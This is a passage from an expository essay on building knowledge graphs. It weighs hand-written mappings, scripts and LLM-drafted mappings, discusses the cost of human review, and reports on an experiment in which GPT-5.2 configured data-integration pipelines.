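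A project can also skip the checking and accept the errors. If 1% of the 10,000 rows are wrong, the graph has 100 wrong rows. Skipping the four hours of review per table then saves time only if each error wastes less than about two and a half minutes later on. This could be true for a search index, where a wrong result wastes a few seconds, but it is unlikely for a list of insecure machine controls, which is the subject of one of Bosch's competency questions.

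Upkeep favours mappings further, because new data doesn't require new rules. A change in the structure of a source does, and Buss and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely with every source added. If each of 20 sources has a 5% chance of changing in a given month, the chance that at least one changes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Such a system needs repairs in most months. A model that redrafts only the affected rules could help a lot, since the reviewer would have only a few changes to read.

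### Regular tables and free text

Plain code may be enough for a regular table, as it was for most of the statistical tables that Qi and colleagues tested. An engineer can write a short script for the stop table faster than they can set up a hybrid. According to Chaves-Fraga, Corcho and colleagues, most production graphs built from structured data still rely on scripts, which they argue makes the graphs harder to maintain, reproduce and trace to their sources. A script therefore suits a single conversion, but a declarative mapping is better if other people will have to change the rules later.

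Code also fails on values that need interpretation. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads an album's duration of "2000" as 2,000 minutes, although the value is almost certainly in seconds. In the paper's system, ordinary code normalised about 237,000 values such as dates and numbers, and GPT-5.2 wrote lookup tables that covered another 114,000, such as "PS4" for "PlayStation 4". An engineer can review a lookup table much as they would a mapping.

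Free text has no columns, so the choice is between a person and a model reading it. *ODKE+* (2025) describes a production system that extracts facts from web pages for a knowledge graph. Its predecessor, described in *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023), works in five stages:

1. One component finds missing or outdated facts in the graph, or selects a web source.
2. Another collects the documents.
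3. Extractors, some based on fixed patterns and some on models, propose facts.
4. A program normalises the facts and groups them.
5. A scorer ranks them, and the system exports the high-confidence facts automatically.

The new version keeps the fixed patterns and adds prompts built around the ontology. A small language model also checks whether the source supports each fact. This addresses errors that pass symbolic checks, such as fault 7, the wrong parent station. The system now covers more than 195 properties, up from fewer than 50, and handles more than 100,000 facts a minute.

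Nobody could review all of that output, since at 20 seconds per fact, one minute's worth would take a person about 556 hours. Experts can still set the ontology and the confidence threshold and check samples, but the remaining errors are scattered, as in any extraction from text. Without automation, the graph would realistically have to be much smaller.

### If models keep improving

The best evidence for more automation comes from Steiner and Bizer. They had GPT-5.2 configure three data-integration pipelines, for video games, companies and music. Each pipeline combined three public datasets, and ordinary code then processed the data. Graduate students had configured pipelines for the same tasks in a course.

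The model matched all 67 source columns to the right target columns, as the students did. Two of the datasets had headers such as "Attribute_1", so the model had to infer the meaning from the values. Configuration took an average of 1.9 hours of unattended computing and cost about $9 per task, compared with an estimated 19 or more hours of human work. The finished datasets were similar in size.

Most of the saving came from work other than mapping. Steiner and Bizer estimate that the students spent at least 58 hours, about 48 of them labelling 5,720 pairs of records as the same thing or different things. Matching columns was one part of the remaining work. The mapping was also much easier than in BLINKG's procurement scenario. The tables were flat, each source column matched at most one target column, and the model may have been trained on the public data.

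If a model's draft mapping costs a few dollars and is nearly always right, paying an expert to write one makes little sense, but someone still has to check the draft, so review becomes the bottleneck. Models are getting better, and Ashiddiiqi and colleagues expect the need for human intervention to shrink. Buss and colleagues argue that users will have to verify mappings because some requirements, such as business rules, don't appear in the schema. Schmidt and colleagues don't expect expert review to become completely obsolete at Bosch either, because its data keeps changing.

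Part of Steiner and Bizer's experiment bears on whether a model could do the review too. When sources disagree, for example about a company's revenue, a pipeline needs a rule for which value to keep. It chooses the rules by testing them on a few examples with known answers. The students looked up these answers by hand. In two other versions, GPT-5.2 supplied them, once from memory and once with a web search. The table shows the percentage of correct values in the final test.

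| Task | Students' answers | GPT-5.2 from memory | GPT-5.2 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Companies | 86.1 | 70.9 | 74.4 |
| Music | 72.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

The model's judgments were about as good as the students' for games and music, and clearly worse for companies. Each test had only 15 to 23 entities, so the small differences mean little. Steiner and Bizer attribute most of the gap for companies to facts that change, such as revenue and headquarters. The model supplied current values, but the data described the past. Telling the model the date of each source might fix much of the problem, but someone has to know that the date matters.

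An easier way to reduce review is to have the model draft the mapping several times and to send people only the rules on which the drafts differ. Buss and colleagues vary the prompt between drafts by reordering the columns, sampling different rows and swapping the source and target. They treat agreement as a rough sign of confidence. This should catch careless errors, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that every draft shares. For example, Bosch has a column called `P_No` that holds a project number. If every draft maps it as a part number, the reviewer never sees the rule.
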